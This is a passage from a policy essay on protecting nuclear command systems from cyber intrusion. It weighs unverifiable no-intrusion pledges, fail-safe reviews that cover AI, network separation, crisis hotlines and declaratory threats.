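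The usual objection to a pledge not to attack command systems is that nobody could verify it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that earlier arms control relied on physical measurement. Inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, but no instrument can detect every piece of hidden code. A state also cannot easily tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, which is the problem behind the cybersecurity dilemma.

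A pledge could avoid the second difficulty by banning every intrusion, whatever its purpose, so that defenders who found a rival's code would not need to work out what it was for. Each state would look for violations in its own networks, as it already does, so none would have to admit foreign inspectors.

This is a good reply, but it leaves two problems. Defenders may miss an intruder for years, as American companies did with Volt Typhoon. A state determined to cheat may also ignore an unverified ban, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

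A pledge would also make any intruder that defenders found more frightening, because spying would no longer be a likely explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is preparing a first strike. If the rival is preparing one, the government has a 90 per cent chance of finding an intruder. If the rival is not, the chance is still 50 per cent, because the rival spies routinely. Finding an intruder then raises the government's estimate of an attack only to about 17 per cent. If a pledge cut the 50 per cent to 5 per cent, finding an intruder would raise the estimate to about 67 per cent, which would be enough to make striking first look better than waiting in the earlier pre-emption example.

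But discoveries of intrusions that do not signal an attack would happen a tenth as often. Whether that trade is worth making depends on what a government does after it finds an intruder. If it can quickly ask its rival for an explanation, fewer intrusions are clearly better. If it can't, the few remaining cases could be very dangerous, particularly now that criminals and individuals can use the same AI hacking tools as states.

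States would also have to give up looking inside rivals' command systems, which they value because it can show that a rival is not preparing to attack. A narrower ban could still allow governments to intercept and decrypt radio messages, which puts no code into anyone's network and which a victim could not detect anyway. This version seems the most realistic, and it would have some effect even without verification if it led each government to require its president's approval for any exception.

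### Measures that need less trust

A state can review its own nuclear systems without anyone else's agreement. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants all nuclear states to carry out these reviews and to include AI in them. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaves as designed and can be tested adequately, but both assumptions may be wrong for AI. Williams adds that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so a review of launch systems alone would miss much of its influence.

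The best argument for such reviews is the search that President Obama ordered after the 2010 missile outage, which reportedly found internet connections at American silos that nobody had worried about before. Reviewers could now also use AI agents to look for weaknesses, much as AISI did on its own platform. Because governments classify what they find, a review can make a system safer without reassuring a rival, though the rival still benefits from a lower chance of accidental launch.

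Separating nuclear from conventional networks would address entanglement, but Acton considers this attractive in theory and very difficult in practice. Separate networks would be costly, and they would not help a state tell whether an incoming missile that can carry either kind of warhead is nuclear. In 2018 he recommended putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes, including civilian ones. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but the system could lose many of them and still work. This proposal would add to entanglement, and Schneider's analysis of networks suggests that it would lower the risk of inadvertent escalation but raise the risk of an accident.

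Crisis hotlines are the cheapest measure. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 2013 they agreed to also use their existing nuclear risk centres to exchange warnings about serious cyber incidents. Each can therefore ask the other about a cyber intrusion, although the answer could be a lie. The telephone call that helped end the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan shows that a line that has not been hacked can help even when neither side trusts the other.

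Kimball recommends building automated "firebreaks" into command systems to stop AI from taking steps that lead towards nuclear use. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to discover that a warning was false. The second change would protect better against hacking, but a state that fears losing its missiles will be reluctant to accept it.

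### How much declarations reveal

Nuclear states usually try to sound both dangerous and restrained in their declarations, because threats may deter attacks but allies and neutral countries dislike reckless ones. Russia's doctrine calls nuclear weapons an "extreme and compelled measure" but lists broad conditions for using them. North Korea describes itself as a responsible nuclear state but promises automatic strikes. Neither country's declarations reliably predict what its leader would do.

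The wording of these threats is better evidence of what governments fear than of whether they would carry the threats out. North Korea would have little reason to write a law about the death or isolation of its leader if it did not worry about losing him. The list in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review reflected concern about ageing command systems and new threats in space and cyberspace, which the review also discusses. Rivals can learn from the wording which systems would be most dangerous to interfere with, even if they doubt the threat.

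Vague wording makes that harder. It also leaves room for misunderstanding about how provocative such an attack is, a risk that the wargame by Schneider and colleagues pointed to. A government might prevent this by telling its rivals plainly that it would regard any intrusion into its command system as preparation for a nuclear strike. Few governments want to be so clear, because they would look weak if they then found an intruder and did nothing.
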